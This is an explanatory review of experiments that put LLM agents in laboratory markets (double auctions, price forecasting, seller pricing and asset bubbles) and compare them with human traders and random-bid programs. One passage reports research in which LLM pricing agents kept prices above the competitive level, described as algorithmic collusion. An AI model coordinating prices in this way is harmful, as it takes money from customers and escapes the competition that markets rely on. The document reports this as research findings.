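# Do AI agents in markets behave like the human traders of laboratory experiments?

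## What do laboratory markets measure, and how is an AI agent put into one?

A laboratory market is an experiment in which people trade, bid, set prices or forecast them under rules set by a researcher, and are paid according to how well they do. Economists have run such experiments since the 1960s and have found that people regularly depart from the rational behavior that textbooks assume. Since 2023, researchers have been rerunning these experiments with LLM agents in place of people. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, reads the state of the market and decides what to do. Researchers have not yet settled whether these agents behave like the people in the original experiments, like the rational traders in textbooks, or like neither.

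The question has become practical because firms have begun to hand market decisions to language models. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) report in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. The rules of existing markets were developed for people. Most centralised financial markets, for instance, are double auctions, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid and an ask meet. Part of the case for that format is that human traders in experiments found the right price even though none of them knew it beforehand. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* that if LLM agents cannot do the same, markets full of them might need different rules.

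### How an experimenter can know the right price

Outside the laboratory, nobody sees what a good is worth to each buyer or what it costs each seller, so nobody can say for certain whether its price was right. The economist Vernon Smith solved this problem by assigning the values and costs himself. Each buyer receives a private card showing how much the experimenter will pay them for one unit of an otherwise worthless good. If the card says $3.00, a buyer who gets a unit for $2.20 keeps the 80 cents. Each seller receives a card showing a cost and keeps any amount they are paid above it.

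Economists call these sums induced values, and the method assumes very little about people's psychology. The main condition in Smith's *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980) is that people prefer more money to less when they give up nothing by choosing more. Smith also denied that the arrangement was artificial, since a share or a bond is likewise worth something only because of what its holder may claim.

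Laboratory markets rest on the premise, which Smith (1976) stated in *Experimental economics*, that the decisions of suitably motivated people in a laboratory have a bearing on theories of the economy at large. Motivation matters because people may find trading tiresome, care about what others earn, or play for fun. Experimenters therefore pay in cash, keep each person's card secret and often add a small commission for every trade, which was 5 cents in the markets Smith described in 1980.

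Two of those markets show why this control is useful. Between trading periods, the experimenter collected the buyers' cards and dealt new ones that raised demand. The traders saw only their own cards and heard the prices that others called out. Because the experimenter had dealt the cards, he or she knew the correct price in every period and could see that prices mostly stayed at or below it early on, then overshot it once the traders had got used to rising prices. Someone with only a record of prices could not have told that overshoot from a real rise in demand.

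Most experiments also repeat the round many times so the researcher can watch people learn. Smith's working assumption was that laboratory results also hold outside the laboratory wherever conditions are similar, and he wanted field tests to check this.

### What perfectly rational traders would do

With the values under control, theory supplies a definite prediction to compare behaviour with, and the prediction depends on the kind of market.

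Where people trade a good, the yardstick is the market-clearing price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers want to sell. Struski and colleagues use 11 buyers with values from $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and 11 sellers with costs over the same range. At $2.50 only four buyers would buy while eight sellers would sell. At $2.00 there are six of each, and the market clears. Those six trades are worth $7.50 to the traders in total, and the share of that sum that they actually obtain is the market's allocative efficiency. (The sixth pair, with a value and a cost of exactly $2.00, adds nothing to the total, so five well-matched trades are enough for full efficiency.)

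Where people forecast a price, the yardstick is rational expectations, the assumption that forecasts are right on average, given how the market works. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, reran a 2009 experiment in which six people advise importers on next period's price. High forecasts lead the importers to bring in more of the good, which pushes its price down. Apart from a little random noise, the rule is

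price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast).

If all six advisers forecast 80, the price is about 41 and everyone is badly wrong. Only a shared forecast of 60 produces a price of 60. But an adviser with rational expectations takes the other forecasters into account and so doesn't always answer 60. If the adviser knew that the other five would forecast 80, the right answer would be about 46.

Where sellers set prices, economists use the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. Fish and colleagues study two sellers with similar but not identical products. With their demand formula and a unit cost of 1, the equilibrium price in a single round is about 1.47, which is called the competitive price. If both sellers charged about 1.92 instead, each would earn roughly 50% more. But either could then raise its own profit for that round by about a fifth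 by cutting its price to 1.66, so charging 1.92 is not an equilibrium in a single round. Over many rounds, charging 1.92 can be an equilibrium if each seller expects the other to punish a price cut. The competitive price is therefore a baseline for measuring competition, and a seller who stays above it is not necessarily making a mistake.

All of this assumes a trader like the *Homo economicus* described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, who has complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to work out which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon questioned whether this "economic man" was a sound basis for theory and proposed replacing him with an agent whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that living creatures have. Deciding in this way, by workable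 rules of thumb, is called bounded rationality. For example, someone selling a house may settle on $300,000 as good enough and take the first offer that reaches it, without estimating what every later buyer might pay.

Such a rule can serve its user well, so bounded rationality does not necessarily mean error. It may also take a different form in a machine than in a person. A language model can take in far more text at once than a person can, but it may retain nothing from one decision to the next unless someone sets it up to do so.

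### From instruction sheet to prompt

To adapt a human experiment for AI agents, researchers start with the instruction sheet. People in the 2009 experiment read that they were advising an importer, that they would forecast the price for 50 periods and that smaller errors would earn them more. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues gave LLM agents almost the same text as a prompt, which is the written input to a model. They replaced mentions of other participants with mentions of other advisers, and added a closing passage asking for a short explanation followed by a number. They also left out the printed table of earnings given to the people, under which a forecast that missed by 7 or more earned nothing for that period.

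Each round is then a new call to the model. A person who sits through 50 periods remembers the earlier ones, but separate calls share no memory, so the program has to resend everything relevant. In the double auction that Struski and colleagues built, every call contains the trading rules, the history of all offers, the agent's own past actions, the best current bid and ask, and a private value in place of the card. The program also picks one trader at random to act, up to 300 times a round, whereas the people in Smith's markets called out their own bids and offers.

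An agent's memory also has to be supplied as text. Fish and colleagues have the model write its "plans and insights" at the end of each period, then paste these notes into the next prompt beside the last 100 periods of prices, sales and profits. In the forecasting experiment, the agents always see the full history of prices and of their own forecasts, and "memory" is the number of their earlier explanations they also see. Markets of GPT-4 agents (OpenAI's leading model when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran the tests in early 2024) settled down when the agents saw three or more of these explanations, but not when they saw one.

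Finally, temperature sets how random the answers are. A model produces text by computing probabilities for the next word or piece of a word and drawing from them. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely candidate, and at a higher one it picks others more often, so the same prompt can yield a bid of $1.80 on one call and $2.10 on the next. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a research agenda by a large group of economists and computer scientists, recommends that researchers report how many responses they sampled, the temperature, and the full spread of those responses, not just the typical one. Struski and colleagues left the temperature at 1 and ran each of their markets ten times.

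An agent's deployment set-up consists of its prompt, its memory, the data it is shown, the form of its output and how often it acts. An experiment tests a model in one particular set-up, and a different set-up can give a different result. When Fish and colleagues changed a few lines at the end of the prompt's opening paragraph, none of which mentioned collusion, the agents' prices changed substantially. Providers also sometimes replace a commercial model overnight with an updated version, whereas a human subject pool, though not perfectly stable, cannot be replaced this way.

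The cash payments have no counterpart in the AI version. The model is instructed to maximise profit, but nobody pays it. In 1980 Smith discussed a similar case, in which people play for make-believe profits. He thought this role-playing could be informative, but expected its results to depend more on the experimenter, the group of subjects and the complexity of the task than results from paid subjects would. Although he was writing about people, LLM agents are sensitive to wording and memory, which is a reason to take his warning seriously and to trust a finding more when it holds across several prompts and several models.

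### Copies of one model, or several models

The simplest AI experiments use single-model markets, in which every agent runs on the same language model. Unlike six human recruits, who are different people, six such agents are draws from one distribution, however high the temperature. In a mixed-model market, the agents run on different models.

The difference matters most where outcomes depend on an average. If six forecasters err independently, some guess too high and others too low, so much of the error cancels, but if all six err in the same direction, the full error carries into the market price. Copies of the same model may also be unusually good at anticipating one another, which would help them in some markets and harm customers in others. Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment with two agents on the same model, then found that prices also stayed above the competitive level when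 the two firms used different pricing agents. Which design is closer to real markets will depend on how many firms rent the same model.

### Stand-ins for people, or traders in their own right

Researchers put LLM agents into these experiments for two quite different purposes, and they do not always keep them apart.

One purpose is to learn about people cheaply. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) argue in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that a language model is an implicit model of a human being, which they call *Homo silicus* by analogy with *Homo economicus*. Developers train models to respond much as a person would, and the training text is full of people discussing what to buy, how to bargain and whether to take a job.

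In one test, Horton and colleagues used a 1986 survey question about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. About 82% of the original respondents called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question, assigning it political identities from socialist to libertarian and varying the size of the increase. GPT-4 judged larger increases more harshly, and was more tolerant when assigned a conservative or libertarian identity. They see such results as a way to pilot ideas, and say the results still need to be confirmed with real people.

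The other purpose is to find out what LLM agents will do when people deploy them. Fish and colleagues contrast their work with Horton's on this point, and treat AI agents as "a completely new kind of economic agent" that needs its own behavioural analysis.

To someone who wants agents to stand in for people, a gap between the two is a defect, and it is reasonable to adjust the prompt or the settings until the gap shrinks. Because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues want to simulate people, it is sensible that they show their main results for the combination of memory and temperature that seemed to match the human markets best. Those results are weaker evidence about an agent that a firm sets up to make money, since the firm will choose its settings for profit rather than likeness to people. A model may also have picked up the original experiments from its training text. That is a worry for both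 purposes, but a more serious one for simulating people, because a stand-in that repeats a known human result has not predicted it.

### Human-like, textbook-rational or neither

LLM agents might behave like people, with the same habits and the same errors in the same situations. They might be textbook-rational and meet the yardsticks that people miss. Or they might have patterns of their own that fit neither description. The answer could well differ between a double auction and a forecasting task, or between two models in the same market. Distance from the yardstick alone can't show which description fits, because an agent can miss the market-clearing price by as much as people do but for a different reason.

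Measurements of a market can also lead to different conclusions than measurements of its traders. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a double auction with programs that submitted random bids and offers, subject only to a ban on trading at a loss. Allocative efficiency still came close to 100%. They concluded that most of the efficiency comes from the structure of the auction rather than the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. High efficiency in a double auction is therefore weak evidence that its traders, human or AI, reason well.

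Average prices can also mislead, because traders who behave differently can produce similar ones. In the markets that Struski and colleagues filled with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, the average price in each round was between $1.82 and $2.13. The range for the human traders in Smith's original 1962 experiment was similar, at $1.80 to $2.03. But the GPT-5.4 agents improved their offers a cent at a time and mostly waited to trade until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. They completed between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round on average, compared with 5 to 7 for the human traders, and left at least a third of the possible gains unrealised in every round.

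Agents can also resemble people individually yet produce a different market. In the importers' market, both people and GPT-3.5 agents gave almost no weight to recent price trends, the trait that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues use as their main measure of likeness. But the human markets typically settled within ten periods, while those of GPT-3.5 needed about 25. The agents relied too heavily on the last price, and when everyone does that in this market, the next price lands on the other side of the equilibrium. When each agent reacts to what the others have just done, small differences in behavior can compound instead of averaging out. *AI Behavioral Science* therefore recommends testing simulations of interacting agents against human experiments that also involve groups, and reporting accuracy separately for the individuals and for the market as a whole.

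## Do AI traders reach the market-clearing price?

In a double auction, buyers outbid each other and sellers undercut each other, which narrows the gap between the best bid and the best ask until someone accepts an offer from the other side. The buyer and seller exchange one unit at that price and drop out, and the rest continue until the round ends.

Suppose four buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and four sellers have costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9. At any price between 6 and 7, the buyers with values of 10 and 8 want to buy, the sellers with costs of 3 and 5 want to sell, and nobody else wants to trade. The market-clearing price lies in that range. The two trades are worth 10 in total (18 in value minus 8 in cost), no matter which of the two buyers trades with which seller.

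The bidding could also end with the buyer at 10 trading with the seller at 5, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and the buyer at 6 with the seller at 3. All six make a profit, but the gains are 5 + 1 + 3 = 9, so efficiency is 90%. The missing 1 is lost because the trades include a seller with a cost of 7 and a buyer with a value of only 6, who would both stay out at the clearing price. Alternatively, the buyer at 10 might trade with the seller at 3 while everyone else holds out for a better price until time runs out. The gains are then 7 and efficiency is 70%. So a market can lose gains either because the wrong people trade or because some trades never happen. Efficiency alone doesn't distinguish the two, but the number of trades helps.

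### Smith's students

*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reported on ten markets, most of them with undergraduates in engineering, economics and business as traders. The first market used the same 22 values and costs that Struski and colleagues later gave their agents, so its clearing price was $2.00. The students raised their hands and called out prices. Each period lasted five to ten minutes and closed when offers stopped leading to trades, after one or two calls for final offers. Everyone then started the next period with the same value or cost as before. Buyers could not resell what they had bought, which ruled out the speculation that can drive bubbles in asset markets.

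Smith did not pay these students, although cash payment later became standard. He asked them to think of their gains as profit and told them to trade at the price on the card rather than not trade at all.

Smith measured convergence by how far prices typically lay from the clearing price (their standard deviation around it), as a percentage of that price. In the first market, this fell from 11.8% (about 24 cents) in the first period to 3.5% (7 cents) in the fifth. He also recorded whether anyone traded who would have stayed out at the clearing price of $2.00. In the fourth period, one such buyer and one such seller traded, which lost about 7% of the possible gains. In the fifth, there were six trades and none involved such a buyer or seller, so the students realised every possible gain.

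Prices converged more slowly or less completely in some markets than in others. In a market where sellers stood to gain much more than buyers, the average price started at $2.12 and took four periods to reach $3.32, close to the clearing price of $3.40. In another, where every seller had a cost of $3.10, the price settled about 20 cents above the clearing price because sellers would not trade without a profit. When Smith repeated this design and paid traders in cash, with an extra five cents for each trade, that reluctance disappeared, and by the third period every trade took place at $3.10.

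Economists have since run thousands of double auctions with people, and efficiency close to 100% is typical. Explaining why has been harder. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) contains what its authors believe is the first theoretical explanation of the convergence seen in laboratories. They prove that any prices and allocations to which repeated double auctions keep returning are equilibria. But the proof assumes that traders bid what the good is worth to them, whereas real traders often bid less in the hope of a better deal.

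### Traders that bid at random

Gode and Sunder's result, mentioned in the previous section, began as a classroom exercise. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls teaching a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock market crash of 1987. Twelve students, mostly MBA students, traded with one another by keyboard, and prices soon settled near the predicted range of $82 to $86. The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder to enter one too.

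Sunder and Gode wrote a trading program with one line of code. A seller asked for a random amount between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. The program had no memory and did not search for a good price. In a market of twelve copies, efficiency was about 99%, nearly the same as for the students. They spent months looking for a bug that would explain this and found none.

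*An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces Gode and Sunder's efficiency figures for five markets. People realised between 90.2% and 100% of the possible gains from trade, and the random traders realised between 97.1% and 99.9%. When Gode and Sunder let the random traders trade at a loss, efficiency ranged from 48.8% to 90.0%.

The random traders do well partly because the auction gives priority to better offers. A buyer with a value of 10 bids 5 on average and a buyer with a value of 4 bids 2, so the best bid usually comes from someone who should trade. A buyer who should not trade sometimes trades first, but this happens most often when that buyer's value is close to the value of the buyer left out, so the loss is usually small.

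Repeated attempts to trade also raise efficiency. If a buyer with a value of 1 and a seller with a cost of 0 each name a random price between 0 and 1, the bid reaches the ask only half the time, so expected efficiency is 50% after one attempt. A second attempt raises it to 75%, and further attempts bring it close to 100%. Sunder reports that when many other traders could compete for the trade, repeated rounds still guarantee an expected efficiency of at least 81% in a simplified version of the auction.

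Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that Gode and Sunder gave the auction's structure too much credit, for two reasons. First, the random traders' prices don't converge. The range narrows within a period, as the most eager traders leave, but widens again when the next period begins. The standard deviation of prices within a typical period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Second, an exchange cannot forbid a buyer to pay more than a good is worth to her, because it doesn't know that value. Traders must therefore refuse losses themselves, and efficiency suffers badly if they don't.

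Both objections seem right, but they still allow a narrower claim, that traders who refuse losses and keep making offers can realise nearly all the gains from trade without any skill. Traders do need to learn a little for prices to settle down from one period to the next. Gjerstad and Shachat describe a program that uses past offers to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, then picks the price with the highest expected profit. Its prices were about as steady as people's, with a standard deviation of 1.74.

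Because even random offers can do well, low efficiency among LLM agents would be more informative than high efficiency.

### The same market with LLM agents

*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (Jia and Yuan, 2024) reports an early attempt with GPT-4, a single five-round run in which prices moved around $2.00 without settling steadily. The September 2026 replication by Struski and colleagues is more thorough, with ten runs for each of three models: GPT-5.4, the smaller and less capable GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the traders in a market used the same model. The table gives each model's average results for the first and fifth rounds. Dispersion is Smith's measure of how far prices lay from $2.00.

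| Traders | Trades | Average price | Dispersion | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (1962) | 5 → 6 | $1.80 → $2.03 | 11.8% → 3.5% | 100% in round 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 47% → 67% |

Every model's prices were more scattered than the students' in every round. GPT-5.4 mini came closest and was the only model to improve as people do, but its prices in the fifth round were still about as scattered as the students' had been in the first. Gemini 3.1 Pro's prices were further from the clearing price at the end than at the start. GPT-5.4's results fluctuated, with efficiency falling to 36% in the fourth round before recovering.

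The human row comes from one class. In Smith's other markets, which had different values and costs, dispersion in the final period of the main test ranged from 0.6% to 13.2%. Of the three models, only GPT-5.4 mini would fall within that range.

The trade counts suggest that the models lost gains in different ways. Three trades between the best-placed buyers and sellers would have captured 80% of the possible gains. GPT-5.4 averaged three trades in the third round and captured 56%, so missed trades account for at least 20 of the 44 percentage points it lost. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 6.2 trades in the last round, when five between the best-placed traders would have captured all the gains. It still lost 9%, mainly because the wrong buyers and sellers traded. Gemini 3.1 Pro started out much like GPT-5.4 mini, then traded less and less until the fourth round, when it averaged 3.3 trades and captured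 58% of the gains.

Much of this depends on when an agent stops haggling. All three models usually improved on the best offer by one cent. But Gemini 3.1 Pro would accept the other side's offer when the two sides' offers were still about 50 cents apart, which tends to scatter prices, whereas GPT-5.4 waited until the gap had almost closed. Closing a $1 gap in one-cent steps takes a hundred offers, a third of the 300 turns in a round, so it is not surprising that so few trades went through.

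GPT-5.4 mini behaved differently as a buyer than as a seller. Over 90% of its sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, while nearly 40% of its buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents. This fits its prices staying above $2.00. Since supply and demand in this market mirror each other, the difference must come from the model's response to its role.

Trading programs have long used the strategy of waiting for others to concede. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes a 1990 tournament at Santa Fe in which 30 programs competed for profit. The winner let others negotiate and took the deal once the bid and the ask were close. It did well among varied opponents, but the report also describes later experiments in which efficiency fell when copies of it became the majority. The parallel is loose because GPT-5.4 agents do make offers, but a market made up entirely of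 patient traders has a similar problem. GPT-5.4 might cause less trouble in a market with other models, but Struski and colleagues did not run one.

The set-up may also have made the agents look worse than they are. Smith's students heard a call for final offers and were told to prefer a trade without profit to no trade. The agents were told only to maximise profit, and their prompt mentioned a cap on orders without giving the number. An agent could work out the limit only from the numbered history of earlier rounds. Struski and colleagues accept that more turns might have produced more trades, but argue that slow convergence is itself a problem because traders miss gains along the way. That is fair, but we don't know how much a better prompt would improve GPT-5.4's result.

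Even so, efficiency of 36% to 91% is well below what Gode and Sunder's random traders achieved in their markets. The comparison is not exact, because nobody tested random traders under the same rules with the same 300 turns. By contrast, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, simulated a market in which households and other small producers trade electricity, and found that LLM agents traded more in early rounds than random bidders did. But more trade doesn't necessarily mean higher efficiency, as the example with three trades shows.

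### Same traders, different rules

If a market's rules explain much of how well its traders do, changing the rules should change how well LLM agents do. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, tested this with four buyers, who valued the good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The market clears at a price between 65 and 70, with three trades that produce the maximum total gain of 120. Each of four models from 2025 traded in ten five-period markets under each set of rules.

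In a call market, everyone submits one sealed offer and the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In a posted-offer market, sellers each name a price and buyers choose one or pass; in a posted-bid market, buyers name the prices and sellers choose. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and a pair trades if the buyer's single bid is at least as high as the seller's single ask. The fifth format is a continuous double auction. The figures are efficiency in per cent, except in the last column.

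| Format | Average | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 98.2 | 92.3 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 2.42 |
| Posted offer | 66.5 | 74.8 | 68.2 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 1.52 |
| Posted bid | 66.2 | 85.8 | 68.0 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 57.1 | 54.4 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 1.91 |

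Human traders usually reach the clearing price faster and more efficiently in a double auction than in other formats. They do badly when they haggle in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat note that in Edward Chamberlin's 1948 experiment, prices were volatile and traders captured only part of the gains from trade. The LLM agents also did worst in pairs, but they did 17 points better in the call market than in the double auction.

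This may reflect the auction rules rather than a failing of the agents. Sunder argues that call auctions may be more efficient than continuous ones for any traders, because collecting all the offers first prevents a low-value buyer from getting a unit just by arriving early. More importantly, each agent in Chupilkin's double auction had only one turn per period, in which it could accept an offer, make one or pass. A seller who asked for too much could not lower its price later in the period. This rule removes the repetition that helps even random traders, and Chupilkin ran no human markets under the same rules. The gap between the agents' 71.5% and the 99% typical of people therefore should not be attributed entirely to the models.

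Missed trades explain most of the losses in the two posted-price formats. The two best trades are worth 96% of the possible gains, but these markets averaged only about one and a half trades. Traders on the choosing side all choose at the same time, so several buyers, for example, can pick the same seller, and all but one of them get nothing. The double auction had nearly as many trades as the call market, which suggests that its losses came from wrong trades. This evidence is weaker, because Gemini 2.5 Flash may have made very few trades without the average showing it.

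In bilateral bargaining, random matching limits average efficiency to about 84%, even if every pair that could profit trades. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that limit. The other models fell far short because many pairs that could have profited failed to agree. On average, about 3.25 pairs per period could have traded at a profit, but only 1.91 traded.

The rules also changed who got the gains. Buyers received 83.7% of them when sellers posted the prices, and 14.3% when buyers did. Chupilkin suggests that whoever posts a price makes it attractive so that someone will accept it. Smith saw a similar advantage for buyers in his eighth market, where only sellers could quote prices. After a first period of high prices, the average price stayed below the clearing price for the next three. Smith instead attributed this to buyers who had overpaid at first and then refused high offers, and to sellers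 undercutting one another, which Chupilkin's sellers could not do within a period.

In Chupilkin's markets, GPT-5 was more efficient than GPT-5 mini under all five sets of rules. This is evidence against the idea that smaller models make better traders, which the replication of Smith's experiment might suggest. Struski and colleagues warn that they did not design that replication to test this idea. A model that does well under one set of rules can also do poorly under another. Gemini 2.5 Flash realised all the possible gains in the call market but only about a third of them in the double auction.

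## Do AI traders create bubbles when they trade an asset?

Unlike the buyers in Smith's double auctions, the owner of a share can resell it, so a trader may knowingly pay more than the share is worth in the hope that someone else will later pay even more. If enough traders do this, the price climbs well above the share's fundamental value, its worth given the expected dividends, any final payout and the interest rate. Economists call a sustained rise of this kind a bubble.

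In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988), Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams tested whether bubbles would form even when every trader knew how likely each dividend was and how many were still to come. Traders still could not be sure what the others would do, and 14 of 22 markets produced a bubble followed by a crash.

Smith, Suchanek and Williams found bubbles less likely, though still possible, among people who had taken part before. In *Experience Does Not Eliminate Bubbles* (2021), Kopányi-Peuker and Weber ran each market three times with the same people and saw sizeable bubbles even in the last repetition.

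Simulated traders can also learn from bubbles. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (2023), traders that learned by trial and error relied less on price trends and more on value after training on more bubbles, and later bubbles were fewer and smaller. LLM agents do not learn this way during an experiment. In the markets below, they could learn only from three practice rounds and the notes they wrote to themselves.

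### A share that is always worth 14

In the standard version of the experiment, a share loses value with every dividend it pays. A share with 15 dividends left, each worth 24 cents on average, is worth $3.60, and a share with one left is worth 24 cents. Some people may overpay because they miss this decline. Two papers therefore test LLM agents in a version where the value stays constant: *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025; since retitled *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*) and *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026).

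Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Every period, a share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, or 0.7 on average, and cash earns 5% interest. After the last period, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. Since 14 units of cash also earn 0.7 in interest, a share and 14 units of cash are equally good investments in every period:

fundamental value = 0.7 / 0.05 = 14.

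Suppose a trader buys a share for 20 with five periods left and keeps it. The dividends, with interest, come to about 3.9 on average, and the final payout brings the total to 17.9. If the trader had kept the 20 in cash, it would have grown to 25.5.

Paying 20 therefore makes sense only for someone who expects to resell. The price also has to keep rising, because a share bought for 20 must sell for 20.30 one period later to do as well as cash. But in the last period nobody has a reason to pay more than 14. In the period before that, nobody can count on reselling for more than 14, and the same reasoning extends back to the start. If all traders were rational and knew this about each other, they would never pay more than 14.

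Traders do have the money to pay much more. They cannot borrow, but interest and dividends raise the cash per share in the market from 25 to more than 150 over 30 periods. They also cannot sell shares they do not own, so a trader who thinks the price is too high can do little to lower it once she has sold hers.

The AI traders use a call market. Each period, a program sets the one price at which the most shares change hands. If every bid is below every ask, nobody trades, but the program still reports the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask as the price.

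### How far prices strayed from 14

The two groups reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Henning and colleagues called most LLM agents "textbook-rational" and warned against using them as substitutes for people. Ouyang and Sui concluded that LLM agents reproduce the habits of human investors, and that these habits produce bubbles.

Henning and colleagues tested six models that were available in 2024. They ran three markets of 30 periods for each model, with 20 copies of the model in each. They also ran 19 markets with 342 people, some at the California Institute of Technology and others online. The agents' prompt closely followed the instructions given to people, including a warning that a share bought for more than 14 near the end might be bought back for 14.

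Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models, also in markets of 20 copies of the same model, but for 20 periods. In the prompt, they told agents to be rational and maximise profit, and that a share was always worth exactly 14. They ran no markets with people.

Both groups measured mispricing by the average squared gap between the price and 14. A constant price of 16, for example, would score 4.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
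|---|---|---|
| People | 429.8 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 113.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 106.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 27.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 18.5 |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 8.6 |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | – |
| Grok 3 | – | 3.1 |
| Six others, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.001 to 0.35 |

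Squaring exaggerates the differences, so the square roots are easier to compare. The human price was typically about 21 away from the asset's value of 14. The typical distance was about 11 for Llama 3.1 70B, the worst of the models, and less than 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the markets of Henning and colleagues.

The human figure is, if anything, too low, because it comes from the average price path of the 19 markets, in which a high price in one market partly cancels a low price in another. Prices in the human markets averaged 31 and went as high as 102. Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, write that people in these markets often push the price to about three times the fundamental value, and that none of the six models reproduced the size or the path of the human bubble.

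The two experiments' price results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, every model's prices stayed closer to 14 than people's did. But the comparison does not isolate the difference between people and models because, unlike the agents, people had 20 seconds to enter their orders and had to choose between lotteries after every round. Ouyang and Sui's markets were also shorter, which left less time and cash for bubbles to grow.

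The table's squared gap of 26.4 for GPT-3.5 looks doubtful. Henning and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5's prices averaged 16.5 and never exceeded 20, which would give a squared gap of about 7. Either figure is far below the human one.

The models also strayed from the right price in different ways. Grok-2 produced a modest bubble and crash. Mistral Large did too, but its price ended below 14. GPT-3.5's price rose without a crash, and trading almost stopped towards the end, when people usually trade more. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced a bubble in reverse, with prices as low as 7 that recovered as the final payout approached. Henning and colleagues saw nothing like this in their human markets. The low prices were not rational either, since anyone could have profited by buying. A model can therefore trade much closer to the right price than people do without being rational.

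### One average, many kinds of market

Ouyang and Sui's evidence for human-like bubbles includes the average price across all their markets, which rises above 14 in the early rounds and then falls back. Few of the models fit that pattern. In the single-model markets, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini account for about 60% of the total squared mispricing, while six of the 14 models priced the share almost perfectly.

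A price equal to fair value may also result from a lack of trading. In the DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B markets, the agents' portfolios did not differ in value. If some agents had bought shares from others, random dividends would have made their wealth diverge. So these agents probably hardly traded, and the price of 14 may be the midpoint between buy and sell orders that were never matched. Not trading is consistent with rationality, because identical traders have no reason to trade a share at its fair price. But it doesn't show that the agents would resist a bubble that someone else had started.

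The choice of models alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because the two models that appear in both experiments behaved very differently in each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.54 in one experiment and 18.5 in the other, and GPT-4o scored 0.79 and 27.6. The prompts, the number of periods and the history shown to the agents all differed, and providers may have updated the models in between. Three markets per model is also a small sample, so one large bubble could change the result.

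Surprisingly, prices were worse when the prompt stated the value outright. This may be because Henning and colleagues specifically warned agents about getting stuck with overpriced shares, but nobody has tested this by swapping the prompts. For now, neither score should be treated as a fixed property of the model. Even a new version of the same model can behave differently, as with Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B.

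All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Ouyang and Sui cite a paper by Cartea and colleagues, *AI Bubbles with Large Language Models* (2026), in which more reasoning effort reduced speculation but did not end it.

### When different models trade together

If copies of one model rarely disagree, a mixed-model market might produce more speculation. Henning and colleagues found that agents ended up with more similar portfolios than people did, and interpreted this as a sign of less varied strategies. In their single-model markets, agents' portfolios started out worth 156 units of cash each and typically ended only 5 to 7 units from the average. Henning and colleagues give no comparable figure for people, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

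They then ran three markets with four copies of each of the six models. In two, the price stayed near 14. The third produced a bubble that looked like the bubbles in human markets but peaked lower, with a burst of trading near its end. The models that had traded rationally in their own markets did not prevent it.

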